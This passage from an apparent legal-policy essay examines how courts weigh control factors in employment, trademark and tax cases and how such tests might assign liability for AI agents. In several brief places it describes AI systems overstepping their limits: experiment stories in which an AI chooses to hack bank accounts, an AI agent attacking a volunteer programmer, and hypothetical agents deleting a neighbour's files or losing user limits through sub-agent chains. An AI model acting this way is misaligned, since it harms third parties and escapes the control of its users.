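Studies of tax cases report much higher figures. Webb (2004) examined 137 decisions from 1980 to 2003 on whether workers were employees for federal tax purposes. A statistical model using eight factors classified 97.1% of them correctly, while always guessing "employee" would have been right 58% of the time. Webb and colleagues later extended the sample to 149 decisions and classified 96.6% correctly. Their eight factors were the hirer's instructions, the worker's importance to the business, control over assistants, the length of the relationship, the method of payment, the chance of profit or loss, the right to end the arrangement and what the parties intended.

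These results are weaker evidence of predictability than they look. Webb and colleagues tested their model on the same decisions they had used to build it, because the sample was too small to set some aside. With twenty possible factors and 149 decisions, a model can fit some coincidences along with real patterns. An earlier study by Stewart classified tax cases from 1940 to 1979 about as accurately with five factors, and only four of those are among the eight in the later model. The factors probably overlap so much that different selections can fit the outcomes of the cases almost equally well.

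Webb and colleagues report other findings that suggest workers and hirers had good reason to be unsure. When they grouped the decisions by type of work and hirer, 85 of the 149 fell into groups where courts had ruled both ways. They also describe eleven rulings that the IRS issued in 1991 to workers at one software firm. The facts were nearly identical, but the IRS classified nine workers as contractors, one as an ordinary employee and one as an employee under a special statutory category.

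The best evidence on how judges use long lists of factors comes from trademark law. These cases concern whether one company's brand is likely to confuse another's customers, not control, but American courts decide them with similar lists and the same warning that no factor is decisive. Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, studied 331 trial court opinions from 2000 to 2004. In 192 of them, the judge had decided after a trial or on a request for a temporary order. The similarity of the two brands was enough by itself to correctly classify the outcomes of 90% of these 192. Adding how closely related the products were raised the figure to 96%.

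The brand owner lost all 71 cases in which the judge did not find the brands similar. A company can compare two names before it launches a product, and a clearly different name is probably safe. It is harder to predict whether a judge will consider two fairly similar names similar enough.

### Findings that follow the result

Appeals courts may send a trademark case back if the trial judge skipped a factor, so judges usually discuss the whole list even when one or two factors have decided the result. Beebe found that judges tend to make their findings on the lesser factors match the result, and called this "stampeding". When judges granted a temporary order because they found confusion likely, about seven in eight factors supported that finding on average, and in 28 of 78 opinions every factor did. Stampeding was much weaker when judges found no likely confusion.

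Beebe had excluded obvious cases such as counterfeiting, and the parties in the remaining ones had not settled, so many of the disputes should have been close. One-sided lists may therefore reflect how judges decide more than how one-sided the cases were. Experiments by the psychologist Dan Simon suggest that people revise their view of the evidence as they approach a decision, until most of it seems to support one answer, and a judge can do this in good faith.

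If that happens in employment cases too, a formula based on judges' findings will look more accurate than it is. Suppose a hirer telephones a courier every Monday. A judge inclined to call the courier an employee may describe the calls as supervision, while a judge inclined the other way may describe them as arranging deliveries. The formula would classify both cases correctly, but it wouldn't help a hirer predict how a judge would describe the calls.

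Parties who can see that they will lose usually settle, so the cases that reach a decision tend to be those in which both sides thought they had a chance. Plaintiffs won 53% of Beebe's 192 cases. A formula that gets over 90% of such cases right probably relies on information that the parties' lawyers could not have had beforehand, such as how the judge would read the facts. Studies of decided cases also miss the easy cases that settle. Webb and colleagues, for example, had no data on tax disputes that ended before trial. Factor tests may therefore be more predictable for ordinary arrangements than the published decisions suggest.

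Larger studies have not removed these difficulties. Reichert, in *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont*, used an AI model to score thirteen factors in about 4,000 decisions by the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office board that hears trademark disputes. The two main factors were again the similarity of the brands and of the products. They correctly classified 99.4% of the results, and adding the other eleven raised this only to 99.8%. Reichert concludes that parties waste money arguing about the rest. That seems likely, but the AI model read entire opinions, including the results, so its scores may share the bias that Beebe found. The board's view of the result may also have influenced what it wrote about the two main factors.

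Neither study proves that judges are deciding badly. Beebe thinks that relying on a few good factors can be efficient and accurate. But the official test does not identify those factors, so a cautious party has to prepare for all of them.

### Two answers for FedEx drivers

Judges can also disagree about what a factor means, or how much it matters, when the facts are nearly the same. In *FedEx Home Delivery v. NLRB* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that drivers in Wilmington, Massachusetts, were contractors, so FedEx did not have to bargain with their union. The court treated entrepreneurial opportunity as the most important factor. Judge Merrick Garland, dissenting in part, objected that the majority had made one factor the focus of the test, and that a single driver seizing a business opportunity could be enough to satisfy it.

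In 2014 the NLRB, the federal board that enforces the law on trade unions, decided that FedEx drivers in Hartford, Connecticut, were employees. Jones Day's *Rejecting DC Circuit Analysis, NLRB Clarifies Independent Contractor Test* (2014) explains that the board refused to treat entrepreneurial opportunity as decisive. It counted only opportunities that the drivers really had, and considered how far FedEx restricted their ability to use them. The DC Circuit, a federal appeals court, had been willing to count theoretical opportunities.

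FedEx's *Brief of Petitioner* called the Massachusetts case "factually indistinguishable" from the Connecticut one. The company had an interest in saying so, but the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2017 and set aside the board's decision. By then, FedEx had gone eight years without a settled answer about the status of drivers doing much the same work.

Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, also ruled against FedEx in 2014, holding in *Alexander v. FedEx Ground* that drivers in California were employees because FedEx had a broad right to control how they worked. The contrast with the 2009 ruling is weaker evidence of unpredictability than the dispute with the labour board, because the Ninth Circuit was applying California's employment law, whereas the D.C. Circuit and the board were interpreting the same federal statute.

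### How doubling two factors changes the winner

The seven illustrative factors for AI agents can be used to show the effect of weights. Suppose a travel assistant books a nonrefundable room on the wrong date. The traveller asked for the trip, connected a bank card, received alerts on a phone and would have benefited from the booking. The deployer had told the assistant to prefer prepaid rooms, could have blocked such bookings and had not included a confirmation screen.

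| Factor | Points to | Equal weights | Two factors doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Traveller | 1 | 1 |
| Granted permissions | Traveller | 1 | 1 |
| Could watch | Traveller | 1 | 1 |
| Benefited | Traveller | 1 | 1 |
| Chose the means | Deployer | 1 | 1 |
| Could stop it | Deployer | 1 | 2 |
| Approved the step | Deployer | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | Traveller 4, deployer 3 | Traveller 4, deployer 5 |

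If one judge weights the factors equally, the traveller bears the loss by four factors to three. If another gives double weight to the power to stop the booking and to the missing approval, the deployer bears it by five to four. Both judges can truthfully say they considered every factor, and they reach opposite results on the same facts.

Of the 21 possible pairs of factors, only three would reverse the result here if given more weight, because both factors must come from the deployer's side. But judges do not choose factors at random, and a judge who thinks the law should encourage companies to prevent mistakes would probably pick the two in the table. The same change would not reverse a five-to-two split, which would become five to four, so the risk of reversal is greatest when the case is already close.

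Whoever writes the list can influence the result in a similar way. In this example, the absence of a confirmation screen counts against the deployer twice, once as a failure to stop the booking and once as a failure to seek approval. Combining those two factors would leave the traveller's side ahead by four to two. Judges do not simply add up the factors, and in 18 of the 331 opinions Beebe studied, the side with fewer factors won. Because judges don't have to follow the count, they can correct for overlap, but a party cannot predict the result by counting.

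### When uncertainty is worth its cost

Judge Easterbrook made the best-known complaint about this uncertainty in *Lauritzen*, a 1987 case about farm workers. He argued that people are entitled to know the rules before they act, and that a test with many unweighted factors leaves them in doubt until a lawsuit is over. In a 1990 case that Beebe quotes, he objected to giving trial judges a heap of factors to "slice and dice to taste". But he accepted in *Lauritzen* that courts may need a looser approach when they have little experience of a subject or too few facts about it.

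The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules tend to be cheaper for conduct that is common and similar from case to case, while looser standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care, tend to be cheaper for conduct that is rare or varied. A rule costs more to create because somebody has to work out its content in advance. A standard costs less to write because it leaves much of that work until after someone has acted, but everyone who wants to follow it must pay for advice, and every court that applies it must work out what it requires.

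Suppose a precise rule for purchases by AI agents would cost $3 million more to draft than a list of factors, but would save $50 each time someone had to work out who was responsible. The savings would cover the extra cost after 60,000 uses, counting both the times companies take advice before releasing a product and the few disputes that reach court. Hotel bookings could soon lead to that many uses. Attacks by AI agents on volunteer programmers, like the one published in Shambaugh's case, are unusual enough that a special rule for them might never be worth drafting. The calculation also assumes that the rule gives acceptable answers, since a badly chosen rule would produce the same error each time someone applied it.

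Supporters of factor tests reply that the uncertainty shrinks with time. In a 1995 trademark case that Beebe quotes, a federal appeals court argued that if judges apply the factors carefully and consistently, their decisions will gradually reveal which differences between cases matter. The Arizona court in *Love* also trusted the weighing of all the circumstances, although it was more concerned with avoiding unjust results than with guiding drivers.

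Trademark law partly supports this argument, because lawyers can now learn from hundreds of decisions that two or three factors usually settle the matter. Webb and colleagues also found no significant change in how courts used the tax factors after 1995, and no significant difference between the Tax Court and ordinary federal courts. Such stability should help an adviser, but courts still ruled differently on similar jobs, and the FedEx dispute arose after courts had been applying the agency-law factors to trade union cases for four decades.

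It is also unclear whether experience makes judges less likely to adjust their findings on the factors to fit a result. In the federal courts of New York and its neighbouring states, which hear the most trademark cases, opinions that found confusion likely were less one-sided than those elsewhere. But opinions from the western states, which also hear many, were among the more one-sided. Even if the law does become clearer as courts decide more cases, the people in the earliest cases have to litigate without that clarity.

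### How lay people divide causality and blame

American juries often decide questions of causation and fault, so a company may need to predict how people without legal training will judge them. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a human user and an AI system both played a part in a bank account hack that caused financial losses, then rated each party from 0 to 100.

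One experiment varied how much the AI system decided for itself. The table gives the average ratings.

| What happened in the story | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

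The participants clearly distinguished a user who chose the means from one who set only the goal, but they hardly distinguished a user who set a harmless goal from one who set no relevant goal. This fits the idea that an open-ended request makes a user less responsible. However, the participants gave much of the blame to the software, which creates a problem for a court because software cannot pay.

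Participants did not treat humans and software alike. In the original version, a user who asked for money received an average causality rating of 51. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI system asked for money and a human decided to hack the accounts, the AI system received about 25 and the human received 92.

Ratings of the user also depended on who else was in the story. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had either ignored its security test results or not run the tests. Participants considered the developer an important cause in both versions, and their ratings of the user fell. They fell more when the user had asked only for money, although in that version the user had also left the system unsupervised. Ratings of the AI system barely changed.

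The last experiment is the most troubling for predictability. Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's average causality rating fell from 51 to 25 and the blame rating from 50 to 28, even though the user had done nothing different. A jury's view of a user could therefore depend partly on whether lawyers describe an AI agent as one system or several parts.

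Participants also disagreed a lot. In the first experiment, the 50 participants' ratings of the user's causality averaged 42, with a standard deviation of 33. Real jurors discuss the case and follow a judge's instructions, which may reduce such disagreement. All five experiments also used the same kind of crime, and people may react differently to an unwanted hotel booking. The results are better evidence of what can influence a jury than of what a jury would decide.

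### A field with almost no decided cases

A company cannot use the formulas from tax or trademark law to predict how a court will treat an AI agent. Even with 149 decisions, Webb and colleagues could not set any aside to test their model. Courts have decided very few disputes about AI agents, and *Moffatt*, the best-known related case, concerned a chatbot that gave wrong advice. Using the factor weights from employment law would not solve the problem either, because Vacca found that they differ even between statutes that use the same list of factors.

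The more general pattern probably carries over to AI agents. If courts adopt a list of seven factors, two or three may end up deciding most cases, whatever the judges write about the rest. Nobody knows yet which ones. The power to prevent harm is a plausible candidate in negligence cases, and the authority the user appeared to give may matter more in contract cases, but these are guesses based on the purposes of the two areas of law.

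Later decisions can correct such guesses only if courts issue enough of them. Companies that expect to lose in public have a reason to settle, as Tesla has often done in cases about Autopilot, and the next company learns little from a settlement about how a court would weigh the factors. AI agents also change quickly, so a ruling about one product may be out of date by the time an appeals court confirms it. The argument that case law narrows a factor test is therefore weaker here than in trademark law, where the basic question has stayed the same for decades.

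Easterbrook's exception for unfamiliar subjects is a good reason to let courts weigh factors in the first unusual cases, but a weaker one for routine purchases, which already follow recurring patterns. For routine purchases, the copyright cases suggest which factors would be easiest to foresee. Payment, benefits and tax treatment predicted results well in those cases, and a hirer can look up all three in its own records. The closest equivalents for an AI agent are its permissions, its spending limit and whether it must ask before paying. A deployer can check these before release, but it often cannot know in advance whether anyone will be able to stop a particular mistake in time. A test that relied mainly on settings would be easier to predict, but the deployer usually chooses the settings and so could influence the result.

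## How factor tests are gamed

A deployer that knows a court will check its settings can choose them to help its case. If courts give credit for a spending limit and the deployer adds one, fewer travellers will lose money. But the deployer might instead add a confirmation screen that it expects people to click without reading, which would help it in court but protect hardly anyone.

Suppose the bakery wants its driver to count as a contractor. The easiest way is to write a new contract that calls the driver an independent business. The bakery could also change a fact that doesn't affect who is in charge, perhaps by charging the driver a small rent for the van while still setting the hours and the route. Both are gaming because they may change the test's result without changing who has real control. The Arizona judges in *Love* worried similarly about drunk drivers who turn off the ignition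 as the police approach.

But the bakery could also let the driver choose the hours, send a friend instead and deliver for rival shops. It would then have given up real control, and a test based on control should take that into account. This may even be the intended result, since the law makes firms choose between directing their workers and avoiding an employer's obligations. An outsider who sees only that the driver is now called a contractor can't tell whether the bakery gave up any real control.

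### Employees and contractors in American tax records

American tax law uses the agency-law control test to classify workers as employees or contractors, and firms often save money when a worker is a contractor. Wilking (2022), in *Independent Contractors in Law and in Fact*, used US tax filings from 2001 to 2016 to examine whether the two labels still correspond to different kinds of work. Tax forms don't record who gives the orders, so Wilking chose six measurable proxies that should vary with control.

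| Proxy for control | Employees and contractors in 2016 | Change in the gap over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income from one firm | Half a percentage point apart at the median | Narrowed |
| Number of firms paying the worker | Median of two for both | Almost halved |
| Distance from home to the firm | Contractors 1.6 miles farther away at the median | Widened |
| Length of the relationship | New that year for 46% of contractors and 34% of employees | Narrowed |
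| Yearly change in pay | Larger for contractors | From over 15 percentage points to about 10 |
| Business expenses deducted | More than a third of contractors claimed none | No employee figures, but contractors' deductions fell relative to their receipts |

The gap between employees and contractors narrowed on four of the five proxies that allow a comparison. It did not narrow on distance, perhaps because a tax form introduced in 2011 often gives the address of a platform's headquarters or a card company. Employees and contractors were most alike among people with below-median incomes.

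The income figures make the two groups look more alike than they are. They count only income of the same kind, so a teacher with a full-time salary and one private tutoring client appears to depend entirely on that client. About half of the contractors in the sample also earned wages from a job.

Wilking offers four possible explanations for the convergence. The law may have become less clear, or firms may be mislabelling more workers on purpose. The proxies may have become worse evidence of control, for example because software lets firms supervise people remotely. Or the work may have changed. Only deliberate mislabelling is gaming, and the trends alone can't show how much of it there was. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online legal scholarship journal, interprets the study as showing that firms "appear to game" the distinction. The best support for that interpretation is a natural experiment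 in the same study.

Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, at 65. If a firm with at least twenty full-time employees has an employee of that age in its health plan, the plan must pay medical bills before Medicare does. At smaller firms, Medicare pays first. A larger firm can therefore save about $20,000 per worker, on Wilking's figures, by turning older employees into contractors outside the plan.

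People change how they work at 65 for many other reasons, so Wilking compared large firms with small ones. If *L* is the yearly chance that an employee becomes a contractor for the same firm, the effect of the incentive is:

(*L* at large firms − *L* at small firms, for workers aged 65 and over) − (*L* at large firms − *L* at small firms, for younger workers)

Subtracting the figure for younger workers removes any lasting difference between large and small firms, which leaves an increase of 0.08 percentage points a year. Employees aged 65 and over at small firms had a 0.27% chance of becoming contractors, so the incentive raised the chance by about 30%. This adds about eight contractors a year for every 10,000 employees aged 65 and over at large firms.

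The effect is statistically significant but small, and there are reasons for caution. Wilking could not see how many full-time employees each firm had, so the study compared firms that issued wage forms to more than fifty people with firms that issued fewer than ten. Wilking also could not see which firms offered health insurance. If firms were trying to save on premiums, the effect should have been larger where medical care is expensive and at firms that pay high wages, but Wilking found no significant difference in either case. Wilking's rough estimate that the incentive leads firms to reclassify a few hundred thousand workers a year is unreliable, because it applies the result to the whole workforce, and most workers are too young for the rule to matter.

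A new tax form also doesn't show whether the job changed. A 66-year-old engineer who becomes a contractor may keep the same desk and manager, or may become a consultant who chooses the projects. Wilking calls the first an evasion response and the second a real response. The experiment is good evidence that money influences how firms classify workers, even though the control test treats money saved as irrelevant. It doesn't show how often the firms kept control of the people they reclassified.

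### Substitution clauses

In British law, one sentence in a contract might defeat a claim to employment rights that most other factors support. Employees have the most rights, and a wider category of "workers" can claim basic ones such as the minimum wage and paid holiday. People in both categories must have agreed to do the work personally, but a substitution clause says that they may send somebody else. Clarke (2011), in *Autoclenz Limited v Belcher and others*, accepted that a genuine right to send a substitute is inconsistent with being an employee, even if nobody ever uses it.

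Autoclenz cleaned cars for an auction company and treated its cleaners as self-employed. One of them, Paul Huntington, had worked there almost full time since 1991 under a contract that did not mention substitutes. In 2007 Autoclenz produced new documents saying that the cleaners could send substitutes, that it did not have to offer them work, and that they did not have to accept any. The employment tribunal strongly suspected that Huntington had signed without reading them. If he had refused to sign, he would have got no more work. Autoclenz also prepared the invoices that the cleaners supposedly sent to it and supplied their materials, for which it began charging 5% in 2007. The charge made the cleaners look slightly more like businesses without changing who ran the operation.

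The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Autoclenz Limited v Belcher and others* (2011) describes how twenty cleaners won claims for the minimum wage and holiday pay. Ordinary contract law would normally have bound them to what they had signed, but the court held that a tribunal dealing with a contract for work must ask what the two sides really agreed. The tribunal was entitled to disregard the written terms because in reality the cleaners had to accept the work and do it themselves. Lord Clarke saw considerable force in an earlier judge's warning that "armies of lawyers" would, as a matter of form, insert substitution clauses, which let a worker send someone else to do the job. But the earlier judge had added that such a clause does count if someone might realistically use it.

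In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), Uber's terms stated that Uber did not direct or control its drivers and that they dealt directly with passengers. The Supreme Court refused to start its analysis from the written contract, because employment legislation exists to protect people who cannot negotiate their contracts. It also held that terms are void if their purpose is to exclude that protection.

The court then concluded from how the service worked that the drivers were workers. They owned their cars and chose their hours, but Uber set the fares and did not tell them a passenger's destination until pick-up. It logged drivers off for ten minutes if they refused too many trips, and could end its relationship with those whose ratings were too low. It also kept drivers and passengers from exchanging contact details, so a driver could not build up regular customers.

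A substitution clause succeeded two years later in a case about Deliveroo, a food delivery company. In 2016 a union asked to bargain for Deliveroo riders in part of north London. Shortly before the hearing at the Central Arbitration Committee, which decides such disputes, Deliveroo introduced a contract that let riders send almost anyone in their place. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that Deliveroo also dropped other controls, such as a rule that riders wear its branding. The law professor Gwyneth Pitt explains in an article for the UK Labour Law Blog (2024) that these changes were valid even if Deliveroo had made them solely to defeat the claim.

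The Central Arbitration Committee decided that Deliveroo riders were not workers because the clause allowing them to use substitutes was genuine, and some riders did use them. In *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023), the UK Supreme Court also relied on the committee's findings that Deliveroo neither policed substitution nor punished riders for it. Riders could turn down orders or stay offline without losing their contracts, and could work for competitors at the same time. The Supreme Court decided only that the riders had no trade union rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the High Court had not allowed the union to challenge the committee's reading of the British definition of a worker.

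Deliveroo had given up real control over who delivered a meal. But this control was probably worth little to the company, because it matters little who carries the food if it arrives on time, and the original rider remained responsible for the substitute. Deliveroo kept control of things that mattered more to its business, such as the fee, usually £3.75 a delivery. Riders hardly needed the right to send a substitute, as Pitt points out, because anyone who didn't want to work could log off. A company can thus satisfy a control test honestly by giving up the control it values least.

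Pitt criticises the Supreme Court for announcing a test with many factors and then letting the substitution clause decide the case. Pitt wants courts to consider how often people use substitutes and weigh that with the other factors. Adding a substitution clause would then help a company less, because it would have to change several facts instead of one. Deliveroo might still have won, since its riders' freedom to refuse work and serve competitors also suggested independence.

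### Moves open to the companies behind an AI agent

Deliveroo's substitution clause depended on real riders using substitutes, but a company that runs an AI agent can change a default setting for every customer overnight. In software, it is also harder to separate what the contract says from what happens in practice, because a box marked "Act without asking me" is both a term that the user accepts and an instruction that the software follows.

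The table lists six tactics that could influence the illustrative factors or make a finding of responsibility worthless. There is evidence that each practice occurs, but its use to avoid liability for an AI agent is largely a prediction.

| Move | What it affects | Documented | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts that nobody reads | Who approved the step | Users approve most prompts and often turn them off | Companies adding prompts mainly as a defence |
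| Terms that call the user the controller | Who appears responsible for the whole task | Companies already use such terms | Courts giving them much weight |
| Broad permissions | Who granted permissions | Some products offer no finer choice | Companies arguing that the user chose autonomy |
| Thin logs | Proof of every factor | Some products give users no structured record | Companies keeping poor records on purpose |
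| Thinly capitalised operators | Who can pay | Firms in other industries, such as taxis | AI companies copying them |
| Chains of sub-agents | Who chose the means | AI agents already pass work to one another | Companies using a chain to hide who was responsible |

The log records exactly when a user approved an action, but the approval's value as evidence of control depends on whether the user read the prompt. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The next month it reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Neither figure directly measures carelessness. Most of the commands may have been fine, and experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some had stopped checking each step and started watching the work as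 a whole. Still, when users approve nearly every prompt, an approval is weak evidence that anyone made a decision.

People want a say in some actions. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor*, asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. After a task in which it emailed a professor, the students' wish for it to ask before acting averaged 4.65 out of 5, and their trust in it averaged 3.10. Students tended to regret delegating when the agent acted without a preview, even if they thought the result was good. This was a short study of a new tool, and people might pay less attention to approval prompts after seeing the same one a hundred times.

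The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with little real control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on operators who had struggled to understand what complex systems were doing.

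An approval prompt can easily create a moral crumple zone. Suppose Alice's assistant had woken her at midnight with a message that it needed to "retrieve your saved details", and she had pressed "Continue". The log would then show that she had approved the break-in. A badly written prompt would have this effect even if Company Y had not meant to mislead her.

A simpler way to game a test is to write terms that call the user the controller. The courts looked past written terms in *Autoclenz* and *Uber*, but those decisions depended on legislation that protects workers, and Lord Clarke's judgment in *Autoclenz* expressly left the rules for ordinary commercial contracts unchanged. A traveller who accepted a travel app's terms would probably have to rely on consumer law to challenge them.

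Companies may also present broad permissions as the user's choice. Pochampally and colleagues write that users of current AI agents cannot set permissions for each kind of action or inspect the plan beforehand. This is a fair criticism of some products but too broad, since Claude Code can prompt users about individual commands. When a product offers only full access, a user's decision to accept it is weak evidence of how much autonomy they wanted the agent to have.

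Pochampally and colleagues also note that users lack a structured record of what the software did and why. These gaps may result from neglect, and courts can discourage them with adverse inferences. A log that fully records only one party's actions would be harder to challenge. A deployer could record every click by the user but keep few records of its own system instructions, so that the user would seem to have made all the decisions.

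Using a thinly capitalised operator may leave the victim with nobody worth suing, even though it does not change who was in control. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the owner of a New York taxi business had divided it among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this arrangement was not enough by itself to make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. An AI company could similarly license its software to a small firm that chooses the permissions and deals with users, and collect the profits as fees. Several factors would then point to the small firm, perhaps correctly, but it would have no money to pay the victim.

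Chains of sub-agents can divide control among so many companies that none seems to have much of it. A travel assistant might ask another company's AI agent to find a room, and that agent might ask a third to pay. Limits set by the user can also be lost in the handovers. If each handover preserves a limit 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the limit survives five handovers about 77% of the time. Every company could then say it had followed the request it received. A court could hold more than one of them liable, as in *Viasystems*, but a victim would still have to identify the companies in the chain.

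### How well the counters work

Courts usually respond to gaming by preferring substance to form. That was enough in *Autoclenz*, where the documents described an arrangement that did not exist. For an AI agent, a court could examine how people use an approval screen. Most adults need over a minute to read 400 words, so if users typically approve a screen of that length within two seconds, the court should treat the approval as little more than a formality. But this method fails when a company really changes its practice at no cost to itself, as Deliveroo arguably did.

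A court can also look for evidence not written by the party it helps. A deployer writes its own terms and prompts and usually keeps the log, but it does not control the records of the hotel or the payment service. Shambaugh's best evidence about the AI agent that attacked him was public data from GitHub. Outside records show what an AI agent did but seldom who told it to do it, so they are better for checking a deployer's log than for replacing it.

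Courts could also give more weight to facts that are more expensive for a company that is gaming the test than for one that isn't. Suppose an approval screen costs a deployer $20,000 a year in abandoned bookings, and getting credit for it in court would save $100,000 in liability. The deployer will add the screen even if it prevents no mistakes. Now suppose courts give the same credit only for a promise to refund mistaken bookings, which might cost $30,000 a year if the software seldom makes mistakes but $150,000 if it often does. Only a deployer with reliable software would then gain by offering it. However, a small deployer with good software may be unable to afford an insurance policy or a refund fund that a large company could easily afford.

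Wilking suggests reducing the reward for gaming. Rules that apply in full once a firm reaches a certain size give firms a strong incentive to stay just below it, so Wilking would phase in the obligations as a firm grows. Dividing damages in proportion to responsibility also reduces the reward. If a company must pay all of a $1 million loss when a court finds it more than 50% responsible, and nothing otherwise, a cosmetic change that moves the finding from 51% to 49% saves it $1 million. If it pays in proportion to its share, the same change saves $20,000. Dividing damages doesn't help with contracts, because a company can't be partly bound by a hotel booking.

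A look-back window deals with control that changes hands at the last moment. In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. Under a test that covered only the moment of impact, the human would have counted as the driver. The regulator's 2021 crash-reporting order avoids this problem by covering certain crashes if the automated system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. The window determines only which crashes companies must report, not who was to blame.

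A similar window could stop a deployer from escaping responsibility when its AI agent hands the task back to the user just before a payment goes through. But a fixed period suits cars better than AI agents, because most crashes develop within seconds, while the Davos negotiations lasted overnight and some of the Claude tests even longer. A company could also design its software to hand over control just before the window opened.

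It would be better for a judge to look back to the last time a person had enough information and time to change the outcome. For the Davos sponsorship, that might be when Heyneman set the task, or when the deployer decided whether to require approval for large payments. A last-second handover would then not help a company. But the judge would have to identify the right moment after the event, so the company would again find it hard to predict the ruling.

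## Rules and presumptions that replace the weighing of factors

Legislatures and courts can reduce some of the uncertainty and gaming of factor tests by deciding in advance who pays, who has to prove what, or which excuses do not count. Several legislatures have done this by naming the operator of a self-driving car, and non-delegable duties have a similar effect on schools and churches. These rules remove much of the weighing, but most still use control at some point to decide who pays.

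Suppose Nadia asks an AI agent to free up space on a home storage drive she shares with her neighbour, Tom. The agent deletes Tom's family films and photographs, and a recovery firm charges him $30,000 to restore them. The deployer sells the agent for tidying up files and let it delete them without a confirmation screen. The developer's tests had shown that its model sometimes deletes files without checking whose they are. Assume courts treat the deleted files as damaged property, and that a court weighing all the factors would hold Nadia 20% responsible, the deployer 50% and the developer 30%.

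| Rule | Who pays Tom | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing factors | Nadia $6,000, deployer $15,000, developer $9,000 | The court's view of each share |
| Presumption modelled on the ABC test | Deployer, $30,000 | Whether the deployer can prove an exception |
| Statutes on automated contracts | Nobody | Tom made no contract |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone Tom can prove was careless | Ordinary negligence law |
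| EU product liability | Deployer, and perhaps the developer, $30,000 in total | Proof of a defect |
| Liability modelled on animals | Nadia or the deployer, $30,000 | Who counts as the keeper |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Probably the developer, $30,000 | Whether the final text covers this model and this harm |
| Joint liability | Any liable party, up to $30,000 | Who is liable at all; the shares come later |

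### The ABC test and its exemptions

In 2004 the delivery company Dynamex turned its California drivers from employees into independent contractors. One of them sued, and in 2018 the California Supreme Court used the case to replace the factor test for the state's wage orders, which set minimum pay and working conditions. Under the ABC test that it adopted, a worker is an employee unless the hirer proves all of the following:

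- A: the worker is free from the hirer's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in fact;
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business;
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

A hirer that fails any one condition loses, so judges can start with whichever is easiest to decide. The court gave the example of a plumber called in to mend a leak at a shop, whose work is not part of the shop's business. A seamstress who sews dresses at home for a clothing manufacturer, by contrast, does the same work as the manufacturer. The court also complained that a test of all the circumstances left both sides unsure of their position and gave businesses more room to evade their duties.

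The B condition is harder to game than most of the traditional factors. Deliveroo could let its riders send substitutes because it cared little who carried the food, but it could not stop being a food delivery company. It could still try to describe its business differently, as companies do when they say they run a technology platform and other people provide the transport.

A California statute, AB 5, extended the test to most of the state's employment law from January 2020. It exempted doctors, lawyers, insurance brokers and many others, and an amendment later that year added more, including many musicians, translators and freelance writers. The state's older factor test applies to most exempt workers, often only if they meet extra conditions. Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million on a ballot measure, Proposition 22, that made app-based drivers contractors. Voters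 passed it in November 2020, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. It applies only if the company lets drivers choose their hours, refuse requests and work for competitors, so companies must still pass a short control test to avoid the presumption.

A version for AI agents could presume that the deployer is responsible unless it proves that the user specified the harmful step, that the step was outside the product's ordinary use, and that the user ran the system independently. The deployer of Nadia's agent would fail the second condition, because it sells the agent for tidying up files. Tom would not have to reconstruct what happened from a log. But because the deployer must prove all three conditions, it would pay the whole $30,000 even if Nadia had deliberately told the agent to delete Tom's folder. That might be too harsh, and it would probably create pressure for exemptions.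 In California, exemptions often went to groups that had the organisation or money to ask for them.

### Contracts made by "electronic agents"

The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", meaning programs used to take or respond to steps in a transaction without a person reviewing those steps at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this definition is broad enough to include modern AI agents. Under the Act, nobody can escape a contract solely because an electronic agent formed it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

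The Act removes the objection that no human took part in the deal, but a court must look elsewhere for the rule for attributing the deal. Baker McKenzie suggests looking at the permissions, credentials and instructions a company gave its AI agent, and at how it presented the agent's authority to others. Most of these already appear in factor lists.

E-SIGN cannot help Tom because he made no contract. Suppose instead that the agent had freed up space by signing Nadia up for $30,000 of nonrefundable online storage. E-SIGN would stop her from arguing that the contract was void because software made it, but the seller would still have to show that the purchase was legally attributable to her.

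The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations body that drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt, first applies any method of attribution the two parties have agreed on. Without one, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result does not by itself prevent this. Nadia would therefore normally owe the $30,000, unless she could not reasonably have expected the purchase and the seller knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. A seller whose household customers usually spend $10 a month might have trouble relying on such an order.

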